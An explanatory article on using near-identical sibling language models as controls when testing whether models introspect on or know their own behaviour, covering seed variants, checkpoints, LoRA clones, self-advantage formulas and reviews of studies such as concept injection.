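# Near-identical sibling models as controls in alignment evaluations

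## What is a sibling model, and why compare a model with one?

A sibling model is a language model built in almost the same way as another, with one known difference. Researchers use siblings as controls, like the placebo group in a drug trial. Suppose someone claims that a model can report on its own workings, or that it has memorised a certain book. If a sibling without that property does equally well on the test, the result does not support the claim. Many such claims come up in alignment evaluations, which check whether an AI system behaves, and describes itself, as its developers intend.

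Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) give a simple example in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Part of their work used OLMo 2, a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI publishes with the training data and code. They gave each model the start of a news sentence, such as "Some cosmetics additionally use olive oil as their", and two possible last words, here "base" and "untrained". They first measured the probability the model gave each word, then asked it, in several wordings, which word was the better continuation or which it was more likely to produce. If a model can look into its own workings, its stated preferences should match its measured probabilities.

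The models' stated preferences loosely matched their own probabilities. Over a thousand news items, the correlation between the two averaged about 0.398, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Song and colleagues also compared each model's statements with the probabilities of its relatives. They used eight models, four at each of two sizes: three runs with different random seeds and a final version that averaged several runs. Across pairs of different models, the correlation averaged 0.395, so a relative's statements described a model about as well as the model's own statements did.

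A sibling model has no access to the first model's internals. If its answers still fit the first model, the reason must be something the two share, such as a good grasp of English and the same web pages in their training data. The first model's accuracy can then be explained without self-knowledge, though this doesn't show that the model has none. When siblings behave alike, the test also has trouble distinguishing self-knowledge from shared knowledge, because a sibling that looked inward and described itself correctly would also describe the first model correctly. Researchers therefore pay most attention to disagreement items, the test items on which a model and its sibling behave differently.

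### How a model is made, and where siblings part

A language model is a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model to its intended use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

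Some developers add a stage between the two. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a "mid-training" stage that takes 5 to 10 per cent of the computation and uses the best text available. For the 7-billion-weight model, the team ran this stage three times from the same pretrained model, each time with the text in a different order, and averaged the results. In the opening case, Song and colleagues describe their seed variants as different random initialisations, but the OLMo 2 runs shared all of their pretraining and diverged only in mid-training, so they were more closely related than that phrase suggests. This makes the control stricter, but it also leaves less that is unique to each model for a test of self-knowledge to detect.

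A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, and the same seed gives the same sequence of "random" choices. In pretraining, the seed usually determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which each new seed redraws both while the architecture and training settings stay fixed.

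Changing either the starting weights or the order of the training data is enough to make two runs differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied them separately and together in small models, five runs at a time. The standard deviation of the final prediction error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also separated the two effects, but measured how much each kind of text contributes to learning. It found that data order may matter somewhat more than starting weights.

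Those spreads are small, but seed variants with similar scores can still give different answers. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new runs of the Pythia models, which are small research models with published data, and changed only the seeds. By the end of training, two runs of the same size agreed only moderately on multiple-choice questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. So models that differ only in their seeds can still provide the disagreement items that a useful comparison needs.

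A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. Each Pythia run has 154 checkpoints, from step 0 (before any learning) to step 143,000. Anyone can load an early checkpoint and prompt it the same way as a finished model.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only a small add-on, called an adapter, while the original weights stay frozen. In place of a table of weights W, the network uses W + γBA, where A and B are two thin tables with far fewer numbers between them and γ is a fixed scaling factor. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable values by a factor of 10,000. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fall behind once the data exceed their capacity. LoRA suits sibling comparisons because a researcher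 can attach two different adapters to one frozen model, and everything outside the adapters is then the same by construction.

All of these studies use the term "log probability". A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of the sentence, which is usually tiny, so researchers add up the logarithms instead and call the sum the log probability. The closer it is to zero, the more probable the text was under the model. In the news experiment, the model's measured preference was the log probability of one last word minus that of the other.

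### Three kinds of sibling

| Kind of sibling | What stays the same | What differs | Claims it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed variant | Architecture, training text and settings | Starting weights, data order, or both | A model has access to its own workings, or recognises its own writing |
| Checkpoint sibling | Architecture, starting weights and all training up to the earlier save | The training between the two saves | A model memorised a text that it met in that interval |
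| Fine-tuned clone | Every weight at the moment of copying | A small, known amount of further training | A self-report follows a particular habit, a text carries hidden content, or behaviour depends on recognising a test |

A fine-tuned clone has learned particular content that its original has not, and it has also had more training, which can by itself change a model's style or make it more willing to answer. A placebo clone separates these effects because it gets the same amount and kind of further training without the content under test. A difference between the two clones therefore suggests that the content had an effect.

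### The control that nobody can observe

The ideal control for a claim about a model is the same model without the property. Such a control is a counterfactual, a case where one condition is different and everything else is the same. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) define memorisation as the effect that training on a text has on a model's ability to predict that text. They point out that once a model has trained on the text, nobody can observe how well the same model would have predicted it without that training. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, after a 1986 article by Paul Holland. Medicine has the same problem, since no patient can both take a drug and go without it.

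A sibling stands in for the model that different training would have produced. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained 400 small models for each of three collections of text, each model on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models therefore trained on any given document and about 300 did not, and the difference between the two groups' average accuracy on the document measured the effect of training on it. The same 400 models allowed this comparison for every document in a collection. Lesci and colleagues object that an average over many runs describes a training recipe rather than a particular model. Their method compares checkpoints of a single model from before and after it trained on a text, and subtracts the change over the same period on texts outside the training data.

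Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to the ideal. The Allen Institute for AI had released a mid-training run of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model along with its seed. Banaei and colleagues repeated that stage from the same checkpoint, with the same text in the same order, except that they replaced 0.135 per cent of the tokens with 7,814 chosen documents. They used the institute's own run as the sibling that had not been trained on those documents. Memorisation researchers call this kind of sibling a reference model.

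The researchers used this set-up to measure how much a control's closeness to the model matters. They tried to distinguish documents used in training from matched ones held back, using the model's log probabilities and a series of controls. A run with another seed gave 92 per cent of the improvement over guessing that the exact twin gave. The checkpoint from just before mid-training gave about 39 per cent, since it lacked the whole stage and not only the chosen documents. Using no second model gave about 7 per cent. The seed variant had the advantage of exactly the same collection of text, which an outsider would find hard to reconstruct. Even the exact twin is not quite the counterfactual for any one document, because it lacks all 7,814 chosen documents.

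Self-knowledge is harder to control for. A developer can leave a document out of training, but nobody knows how to remove a model's access to itself while keeping all its other knowledge. So the sibling used here has the general knowledge and lacks only the connection to the model that the report is about.

### What weaker controls leave open

Many tests of self-knowledge check only whether a model choosing between two answers does better than chance. Success shows that the answers carry some information, but not where that information came from. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, give the example of a sleeping person whose temperature an experimenter takes. On waking, the person looks at the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the same thermometer.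 Similarly, a model that describes its own state after rereading its own output is using evidence that others could also read.

They therefore reserve the word introspection for privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence and no more computation lacks. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly asks what an external observer with the same behavioural data could know. Under this definition, accuracy alone cannot settle whether a model introspects. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and looks for further evidence in the network's internal processes. The conclusions of a behavioural test depend on the choice of outside observer.

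A person is a poor control for testing how well a model predicts its own answers. People have not read the model's training text, do not process language as tokens, and cannot easily judge which of two odd continuations a network would favour. If a model predicts its own answers better than a person does, the advantage may come from knowledge that any language model has.

A model from another family shares some of that knowledge, but it also differs in training text, architecture, size and post-training. Any of these differences could make it worse at predicting the first model than that model is at predicting itself, even without introspection. In the paper on linguistic knowledge, Song, Mahowald and Hu raise this point against an earlier experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues, which compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with predictions by other models that had learned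 the same facts about it. They controlled for similarity by sorting pairs of models into five grades: a model with itself, seed variants, the base and post-trained versions of one model, other members of the same family, and all other pairs. The more similar the two models are, the harder it is to explain any remaining advantage by anything except a model's access to itself.

Seed variants remove most of these differences, but a variant can still be a worse model by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues found sudden jumps in training error and unusual test scores in two of the ten Pythia runs with 410 million weights, the largest size they studied. If a model predicted its own behavior better than one of those two runs could predict it, that would prove little.

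Researchers have brought siblings to bear on five kinds of claim:

- A model has privileged access to its own knowledge, habits or likely answers.
- A model has memorised a particular text from its training data.
- A model can tell its own writing from the writing of others.
- A text carries hidden content that some models can read and others cannot.
- A model can tell that it is being tested, and behaves differently because of it.

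## How is a model's advantage over its sibling calculated?

A test of self-knowledge has a reporter, the model that makes a prediction, and a target, the model that the prediction is about. For example, a researcher might ask a model whether it would change its answer if a user disagreed, then run the target with and without the disagreement and score the prediction against what happened. A model's self-advantage is how much better its predictions match its own behavior than they match a sibling's behavior, or than the sibling's predictions match the model's behavior.

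A model's advantage over its sibling can be calculated with two different subtractions, which can give different answers. Below, AB is the score of model A's reports about its sibling B, AA is the score of A's reports about itself, and BA is the score of B's reports about A.

### One reporter, two targets

A researcher can keep the reporter fixed and change the target, which gives AA − AB. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, did this with checkpoint siblings. They trained a model to state how its answer would change if a cue, such as a suggested answer, were removed from the prompt. The training also shifted the model's answers a little, so the team could score the same reports against both the trained model and the checkpoint it started from. One model wrote all the reports, so a difference in reporting skill can't explain a gap between the two scores.

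The gap could still arise because one target is easier to predict. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, give the example of a model that changes its answer on only 5 per cent of edited prompts. A reporter that always predicts "no change" is right 95 per cent of the time without using any information about individual prompts. Zeng, Assis and Wang therefore subtract a dummy predictor's score from the reporter's. For yes-or-no questions, the dummy always gives the target's most common answer, so the reporter in this example drops from 95 to 0.

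The subtraction doesn't correct for a target that is easy to predict because it behaves sensibly from one item to the next. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked six models to predict how well each of the six, identified by name, would do in different exam subjects. The other five models' predictions for Meta's Llama 3.3 correlated with its real results at about 0.39 on average, while their predictions for themselves averaged 0.18. Four of the five predicted Llama's results better than their own, which could be mistaken for greater knowledge of Llama. Guo and colleagues checked for this problem by training a fresh copy of their original model to explain the changed model. The copy scored 78.5 per cent, the same as the changed model had scored when explaining the original, so the changed behaviour was no easier to learn.

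### Two reporters, one target

The advantage can also be calculated with the target fixed, as AA − BA, which is A's accuracy at predicting itself minus B's accuracy at predicting A. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this design for trained self-prediction in *Looking Inward*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to predict the same kinds of properties of Llama's answers. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. Both models were predicting the same behaviour, so the gap can't be explained by one having an easier target.

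The calculated advantage depends partly on the sibling's skill, so a weak sibling can create a false advantage and a skilled one can hide a real one. Zeng and colleagues trained models to estimate how often an edit would change an answer, and found that a stronger model from Alibaba's Qwen family could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could.

Blandfort and Pawar had a similar problem when they gave models records of their own past behaviour. The models' predictions for new situations had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same records, but it may have been the better reader. So they also had each of six models read the records of all six, and compared each reader's predictions from its own record with its predictions from the others'. The average correlation was 0.24 for a model's own record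 and 0.25 for the others', so models had no advantage in reading their own records.

### The crossed design

Using both models as reporters and both as targets removes both problems. Take these invented scores, in per cent correct:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter A | 72 | 70 |
| Reporter B | 69 | 73 |

The formula is

self-advantage = (AA + BB − AB − BA) / 2

which here gives (72 + 73 − 70 − 69) / 2 = 3 points. Each reporter appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its general skill cancels. The same goes for how easy each target is. In this table the two reporters are equally skilled, with an average of 71 each, but B is the easier target by one point. Scoring reporter A alone against both targets gives an advantage of 2 points, and scoring reporter B alone gives 4. The crossed figure lies between them.

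Binder and colleagues trained pairs of models in both directions for this reason. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Putting all four of their numbers into the formula gives a self-advantage of 14.75 points. (Strictly, each "reporter" in their experiment was two separately trained copies of a model, one for each target.)

With more than two models, the same calculation is the models' average score on themselves minus their average score on each other. Blandfort and Pawar did this for twelve model configurations and got 0.27 and 0.25 on a correlation scale, a self-advantage of 0.02. Differences in reporter skill and target ease cancel exactly only if every reporter has a score on every target. The calculation also assumes that skill and ease add together, which fails near 100 per cent, where a good reporter has little room to do better on an easy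 target.

Crossing doesn't remove the effect of different training. If Llama and GPT-4o are each good at predicting the kind of answer their own training produces, AA and BB rise and AB and BA fall, just as they would if the models had self-knowledge.

### Why only disagreement items count

Siblings often behave alike, which limits how large a gap can be. Suppose one reporter's answers are scored against two targets on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a model would change its mind. If both targets do the same thing, the report is right about both or wrong about both, so the question adds nothing to AA − AB. The report is right about exactly one target whenever the two behave differently.

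Let d be the share of items on which the targets disagree, and p the share of those items on which the report matches the reporter's own behaviour. The report matches the sibling on the remaining 1 − p. So

AA − AB = dp − d(1 − p) = d(2p − 1)

If a model and its sibling disagree on 80 of 1,000 items (d = 8 per cent), and the reports match the model itself on 75 per cent of those (p = 75 per cent), then they match the model on 60 items and the sibling on 20. The gap is 40 items in 1,000, or 4 percentage points. The other 920 items don't affect it because the model and its sibling agree on them.

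The uncertainty depends on those 80 items too. The standard error of p is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 80), about 4.8 percentage points, so a 95 per cent interval for p runs from roughly 66 to 84 per cent, which puts the gap between 2.5 and 5.5 points. A fresh sample of 1,000 items would contain a different number of disagreements, and allowing for that widens the interval for the gap slightly, to between 2.3 and 5.7 points.

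Both models answer the same 1,000 questions, so their scores should be compared question by question. Guo and colleagues use the exact McNemar test, which looks only at the disagreement items and computes how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly. Eighty tosses would split 60 to 20 or worse less than once in 10,000 tries. Treating the scores as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 questions would give an interval of about 4 points either side of the gap if both scores were near 70 per cent, making a 4-point gap hard to tell from zero. None of these figures covers variation from the training seed, which takes more training runs to measure.

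The gap can never be larger than d, the share of items on which the two models disagree. If they disagree on 2 per cent of items, a model whose reports about itself are all correct will beat its sibling by only 2 points. A small gap can therefore go with a strong tendency to resolve disagreements in the model's own favour, so it makes sense to report p, the share resolved that way, as well. For Guo and colleagues' models, p was 79, 82 and 63 per cent on three kinds of question. Some of their questions had more than two possible answers, so a report could match neither the model nor its sibling. In that case, the gap is d times the difference between the share of disagreements where the report matches the model and the share where it matches the sibling.

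A high p can still come from an easy target. Suppose that wherever the siblings disagree, A gives the answer most people would expect and B gives an odd one. Reports by A based on common sense might match A on 75 per cent of these items, but B's reports, based on the same common sense, would also match A on 75 per cent and B on only 25 per cent. If p is measured for both reporters, the crossed formula becomes

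self-advantage = d(p for A + p for B − 1)

and 0.75 + 0.25 − 1 is 0, as it should be. The 3-point advantage in the table above would arise, for instance, if the siblings disagreed on 8 per cent of items and A and B sided with themselves on 62.5 and 75 per cent of them.

### Allowing for similarity

When a study has many models, some close relatives and some not, a regression can use all the pairs together. Song and colleagues introduced this method for self-knowledge in their work on language models' linguistic judgements. In general form it is

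fit = a + b(similarity) + c(same model)

Each pair of a reporter and a target is one data point. Fit is how well the reports match the target's behaviour. Similarity is how alike the two models behave, for example the correlation between the probabilities they give to the same words, and is calculated without using the reports. "Same model" is 1 when a model reports on itself and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is how much fit increases with similarity, and c is the extra fit when a model reports on itself, beyond what similarity predicts.

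A model's similarity to itself is always 1, so c is how much better models fit themselves than the line through all the other pairs predicts at a similarity of 1. Suppose pairs with similarities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 have fits of 0.16, 0.20 and 0.24. The line through them reaches 0.30 at similarity 1, so if models fit themselves at 0.36, c is 0.06. But there are no observed pairs between 0.7 and 1, and if the true relation bends upwards there, the curve alone could explain a fit of 0.36. Seed variants with a similarity of about 0.97 would help to distinguish the two explanations. If they fit one another at about 0.35, the relation is curved, and if they fit at 0.29, being the same model makes a difference.

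Adding more distant models doesn't solve this, because they only constrain the far end of the line. The number of pairs is also a poor guide to how precise c is. Song and colleagues' 21 models make 441 ordered pairs, but only 21 of those pair a model with itself, and pairs that share a model are not independent evidence.

In terms of the regression, the crossed self-advantage between two siblings with similarity s equals b(1 − s) + c, if skill and ease cancel as before. With b at 0.2, similarity alone produces an apparent advantage of 0.10 between models at s = 0.5 but only 0.006 between siblings at s = 0.97, which is why it helps to use very close siblings.

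### How close should a sibling be?

Very close siblings have the opposite drawback, because they share the inner states that a self-report is supposed to describe. A correct report about one is therefore also correct about the other. If both models report their own states equally well, all four scores are high and the self-advantage is close to zero.

A model could predict itself by self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then reading off the property in question, such as whether the answer is an even number. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that this can count as privileged access, because nobody can recover the simulated answer from the prompt alone. But a twin can run almost the same simulation. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of something like this even between unrelated models. When they showed a model the test questions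 and asked it to predict another model's exam results, its predictions correlated at 0.28 with its own results and only 0.21 with the other model's. They think the predicting model worked through the questions itself and that its own answers influenced its predictions.

Evidence also suggests that access comes in degrees. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) had several models explain what happens inside Llama 3.1 8B. The models whose activations (the numbers a network computes while it processes text) were more like Llama's gave better explanations. If that holds generally, a seed variant has only slightly worse access than the model itself.

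The regression can fail to detect perfect self-knowledge. If a model's reports match its behaviour exactly, and fit and similarity are both measured as correlations, the reports fit any target exactly as well as the model resembles that target. The regression then gives a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, which means no "same model" effect. Random errors in the reports would lower b but leave c at zero. The coefficient c would be positive if the reports mainly captured what is peculiar to the model, since such reports would fit even close relatives poorly.

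So c = 0 is weak evidence against self-knowledge, and p is the better measure for close siblings. The perfect self-reporter has a p of 100 per cent no matter how rarely it and its sibling disagree, but finding rare disagreements takes many test items.

A high p is also ambiguous, because a model can predict itself better than it predicts its sibling without inspecting itself. Suppose one seed variant has learned, wrongly, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, while its sibling has learned that it is Canberra. Asked to predict either its own answer or its sibling's, each might give the city it has learned, which would be right for itself and wrong for its sibling. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, interprets the existing self-prediction results similarly. On this reading, models do predict themselves better because each has access to the abstractions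 it has learned, but this doesn't demonstrate explicit awareness of its own processing. Even if a model beats one sibling, another outsider might still do as well as the model. In the set-ups that Singh and colleagues studied, a linear probe, a simple statistical predictor that saw only the numerical form of the input text, matched the model's own performance.

### What a null result means

A model may show no self-advantage for several reasons, and the other numbers help to distinguish them. If its reports fit its own behaviour no better than the dummy predictor does, they have no accuracy above that baseline for the sibling comparison to explain, and the model may have misunderstood the question. If the siblings almost never disagree, the test could not have found an advantage.

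A null result is informative when there are many disagreement items and p is close to 50 per cent for both reporters. With 80 such items and a p of exactly 50, the 95 per cent interval for each reporter runs from 39 to 61 per cent, which puts each reporter's gap within about 1.8 points of zero. So the reports contain little about what sets the model apart from its sibling, though they may still draw on states that both models share.

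Interpreting the advantage also requires knowing how much of a model's behaviour is specific to it. Blandfort and Pawar estimate this share as 1 − (r/k)², where r is the correlation between the model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the other models, and k is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. The share was about 0.04 for exam subjects, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 0.97 on some tests of whether AI agents follow a company's policy. Finding no self-knowledge on the exam subjects is therefore very weak evidence that a model lacks it.

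Finding no self-advantage is easier to interpret when the two models are dissimilar than when they are near-identical, because differences in training and design should have increased the advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen and a Llama model of about the same size to predict both themselves and each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The shared-state explanation is weaker here because the models come from different developers, though it is still possible.

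### Choosing the items

Items on which two models agree carry no information about the gap between them, so researchers often select items on which models differ. Song and colleagues started with 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and kept the 294 pairs on which at least 5 per cent of their models disagreed. Two particular seed variants could still agree on many of those. For word prediction, they instead added nonsense sentences and random strings of words, which have no correct answer that would lead the models to agree.

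Scoring only the items on which the siblings disagree makes better use of a test but changes what it measures. Disagreements tend to occur on borderline items, where a model might answer differently on another day. If a researcher samples each model's behaviour once and uses the same samples to choose items and to score reports, some of the disagreements are due to chance. Suppose half are, and that p, the share of reports that match the model's own behaviour, is 75 per cent on real disagreements and 50 per cent on chance ones. The measured p is then 62.5 per cent, which understates the self-advantage. Choosing items with one set of samples and scoring with another doesn't remove the chance disagreements, but it shows how many disagreements recur. Sampling each model many times per item removes most of the chance disagreements.

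Selecting items can also exaggerate a model's advantage. A p of 75 per cent on hand-picked items may correspond to an advantage of 4 points on ordinary ones, so readers also need d, measured before selection. Choosing items based on whether the reports were right makes the result circular.

Fine-tuned clones ease the dilemma, because a researcher can train two copies of a model to disagree often about one kind of question while keeping them nearly identical elsewhere. This produces many items on which they disagree, without introducing another model family's training data or skills.

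## Without special training, do models know themselves better than they know a sibling?

Tests of linguistic knowledge have not found that models know themselves better than they know a sibling. The best evidence that models without special training have some access to their own internal states comes instead from experiments in which researchers alter a model's activations while it runs and ask it whether it detects a change.

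### Grammar and word prediction

Song and colleagues ran 21 open models on five test sets, including the news sentences with two possible last words. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 families and had between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights.

Another set tested grammar, with pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". The measured preference was again a difference in log probability, here between the two whole sentences. The researchers used eight prompts to get a model's stated preference. Some asked which sentence was better, or which one the model was more likely to produce, and others asked about one sentence at a time. The possible answers were always "1" and "2", and the researchers calculated the stated preference from their log probabilities. They also swapped the order of the options and averaged the results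 to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

The models usually preferred the grammatical sentence by either method, but the two methods often disagreed about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25. On the 294 pairs kept because models disagreed about them, the correlation between a model's stated and measured preferences never exceeded 0.25, so the statements had little accuracy that self-knowledge could explain. A model's statements also matched the measured preferences of its seed variants, its base or post-trained version and other members of its family about as well as they matched its own. The match was significantly worse only for unrelated models, by 0.03.

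The other four sets, with 1,000 items each, tested word prediction on sentences from Wikipedia, news from late October 2024, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The table gives the regression results for all five sets. The first row shows how much the fit rises as the similarity between two models goes from 0 to 1. The other rows show how much better a model's statements fit each kind of relative than they fit the model itself, after allowing for similarity. Asterisks mark figures that chance is unlikely to explain.

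| | Grammar | Wikipedia | News | Nonsense | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of similarity | 0.10* | 0.40* | 0.83* | 0.49* | 0.56* |
| Seed variant | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.020 |
| Base or post-trained version | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Same family | 0.052* | 0.048* | 0.055* | 0.065* | 0.065* |
| Unrelated | 0.050* | 0.048* | 0.070* | 0.079* | 0.089* |

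If models had privileged access, the figures for relatives should be negative, and none of them is, though on the full set of 1,048 grammar pairs the figure for seed variants was −0.017, which chance could explain. On grammar, a model's statements fit unrelated models slightly worse than they fit the model itself, but the gap is smaller than the difference in similarity predicts. The positive figures for distant relatives therefore don't mean that models know unrelated models better than themselves. The relation between similarity and fit may not be a straight line.

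The eight OLMo 2 models gave similar results on the other test sets and on the news items. The difference between how well statements fit the model that made them and how well they fit the other models ranged from −0.011 to 0.008 across test sets, and chance could explain all of these differences. More than half of the comparisons between different models paired a 7-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter one. The models still didn't predict themselves best, although this difference in size should have made it easier.

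### What the OLMo 2 seeds vary

The paper's appendix, unlike its main text, correctly describes the OLMo 2 seed variants as runs on the same data in different orders. According to Walsh and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight model had already trained on 3.9 trillion tokens when the runs split, and each run then trained on another 50 billion, about 1.3 per cent of its total. The 13-billion-weight runs shared 5 trillion tokens and then trained on 100 billion each, about 2 per cent. Over this last stage the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, fell steadily to zero, so the differences in order had less and less effect.

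The fourth model at each size isn't an independent sibling either, because it is an average that includes the three runs. At 13 billion weights, the average also includes a longer run of 300 billion tokens.

On the grammar pairs, the seed variants' measured preferences were so similar that Song and colleagues couldn't distinguish the similarity score from a perfect 1. Even a model with perfect knowledge of its own preferences would therefore have shown almost no advantage. The models' statements correlated poorly even with their own probabilities, which rules out perfect knowledge but not weak access to states that all the seed variants share. Testing for such access would require variants that differ from the start of pretraining, as the PolyPythias runs do, and that are large enough to answer questions about language.

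### Does introspection require privileged access?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose calling a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. A model could meet this definition without outperforming its sibling at anything.

Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two cases involving Google's Gemini models. In the first, Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, which supposedly included reading the poem aloud several times. It had no means of doing so, and they conclude that the description most likely imitated how people talk about writing.

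The second case is about sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's text is. A language model gives each possible next token a score, z. The software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If one token scores 2 points higher than another, it is about 55 times as likely at a temperature of 0.5 and about 4 times as likely at 1.5.

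Users can change the temperature from one conversation to the next, so a model can't have learned the current value in training. But it can read its own text and judge how predictable that text is. At a low temperature, Gemini described its replies as consistent and correctly concluded that the setting was low. Given the same prompt at a high temperature, it did not report the setting accurately. Comșa and Shanahan count the correct kind of report as a minimal case of introspection.

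They deliberately leave privileged access out of their definition. On some accounts of the human mind, people learn about their own mental states much as they learn about other people's, by interpreting actions and words. If those accounts are right, requiring privileged access would exclude much of what people ordinarily call introspection. The lighter definition still excludes fluent imitation, such as the story about reading the poem aloud.

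Song and colleagues, in the paper that used the thermometer example, object that this kind of introspection has no practical advantage over outside evaluation. They therefore require privileged access, meaning that an outsider using no more computation could not get the information as reliably. Without the limit on computation, nothing would count as introspection, because an outsider with a copy of the weights could in principle recompute anything the model computes.

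To test the temperature case, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), and then to say whether their temperature was high or low. The real temperature ranged from 0 to 2. When told to write a crazy sentence, the models nearly always answered "high", and when told to write a factual one, they nearly always answered "low", whatever the real setting.

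The second experiment kept only sentences written at temperatures of up to 0.5 or at least 1.5. Models did no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the prompt and the sentence, and neither judgement was better than chance. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) nevertheless summarises this result by saying that an outside model can infer the temperature equally well.

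These comparison models are not near-identical, but all of them performed at chance, so there was no success for a sibling to match. Temperature is also an unusual thing to ask a model about because it acts only after the network has computed its scores. The network can detect it only through the text, which anyone else can read, so a failure here is weak evidence about states inside the network.

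### Classifiers that see only the input

In other experiments, researchers have asked models about their activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examines two of these experiments, using simple classifiers instead of a second language model as the outside observer.

In one study, Li Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations as it read short sentences describing good and bad behaviour, such as telling a baby you love or hate her. They labelled each sentence by where its activations fell along a chosen direction, then showed the model some labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. Models did well above chance. They may have access to their own activations, but if the direction separates good behaviour from bad, a model can also get the labels right by judging the behaviour.

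Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested this by shuffling the moral labels before using them to find a direction. The new direction was still a property of the model's activations but no longer corresponded to a moral difference, and accuracy fell almost to the level of always giving the most common label. For directions chosen without moral labels, a simple classifier matched or beat the models when given only the numerical codes for the words, taken before the network had processed them. The failure on shuffled labels is weaker evidence by itself, because a model might have access only to directions that it uses.

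The other experiment, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, concerned conflicts between what a model had learned and what its prompt said, such as when the prompt said that the capital of France is Rome. Models had to predict which of three groups each belief would fall into on a measure of its strength. Llama 3 70B was right 46 per cent of the time about the learned belief and 54 per cent about the one in the prompt. Classifiers that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50 and 55 per cent of the time. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the same classifiers also did better than the model on both beliefs.

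A classifier that sees only two names can't share the model's inner states, as a sibling could, so its success shows that the task doesn't require those states.

### The same model without the injection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested Claude models with a method called concept injection. The researcher records a model's activations when it is asked about a word, such as "bread", and subtracts its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept. The researcher then tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into it, asks whether it detects one and what it is about, and adds the difference to the model's activations while it answers.

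Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection was at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network. The control used the same model and prompt without an injection. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials.

This control is closer than any seed variant, because the weights are identical and only the activations differ. Training data, writing style and skill at answering questions can't explain a difference in the reports. If the model reports the injection before the concept has influenced anything it has written, the text contains no clue either, and an outsider who saw only the prompt would have to guess.

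To check whether the injection made a model more inclined to say yes to anything, Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The share of yes answers didn't rise. Injected random numbers had to be several times stronger than concepts to have any effect, and even then the model reported something on only 9 of 100 trials.

Another experiment tested whether the timing of the injection mattered. Lindsey forced Claude to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey had injected the concept of bread before the forced word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the forced word didn't have a similar effect.

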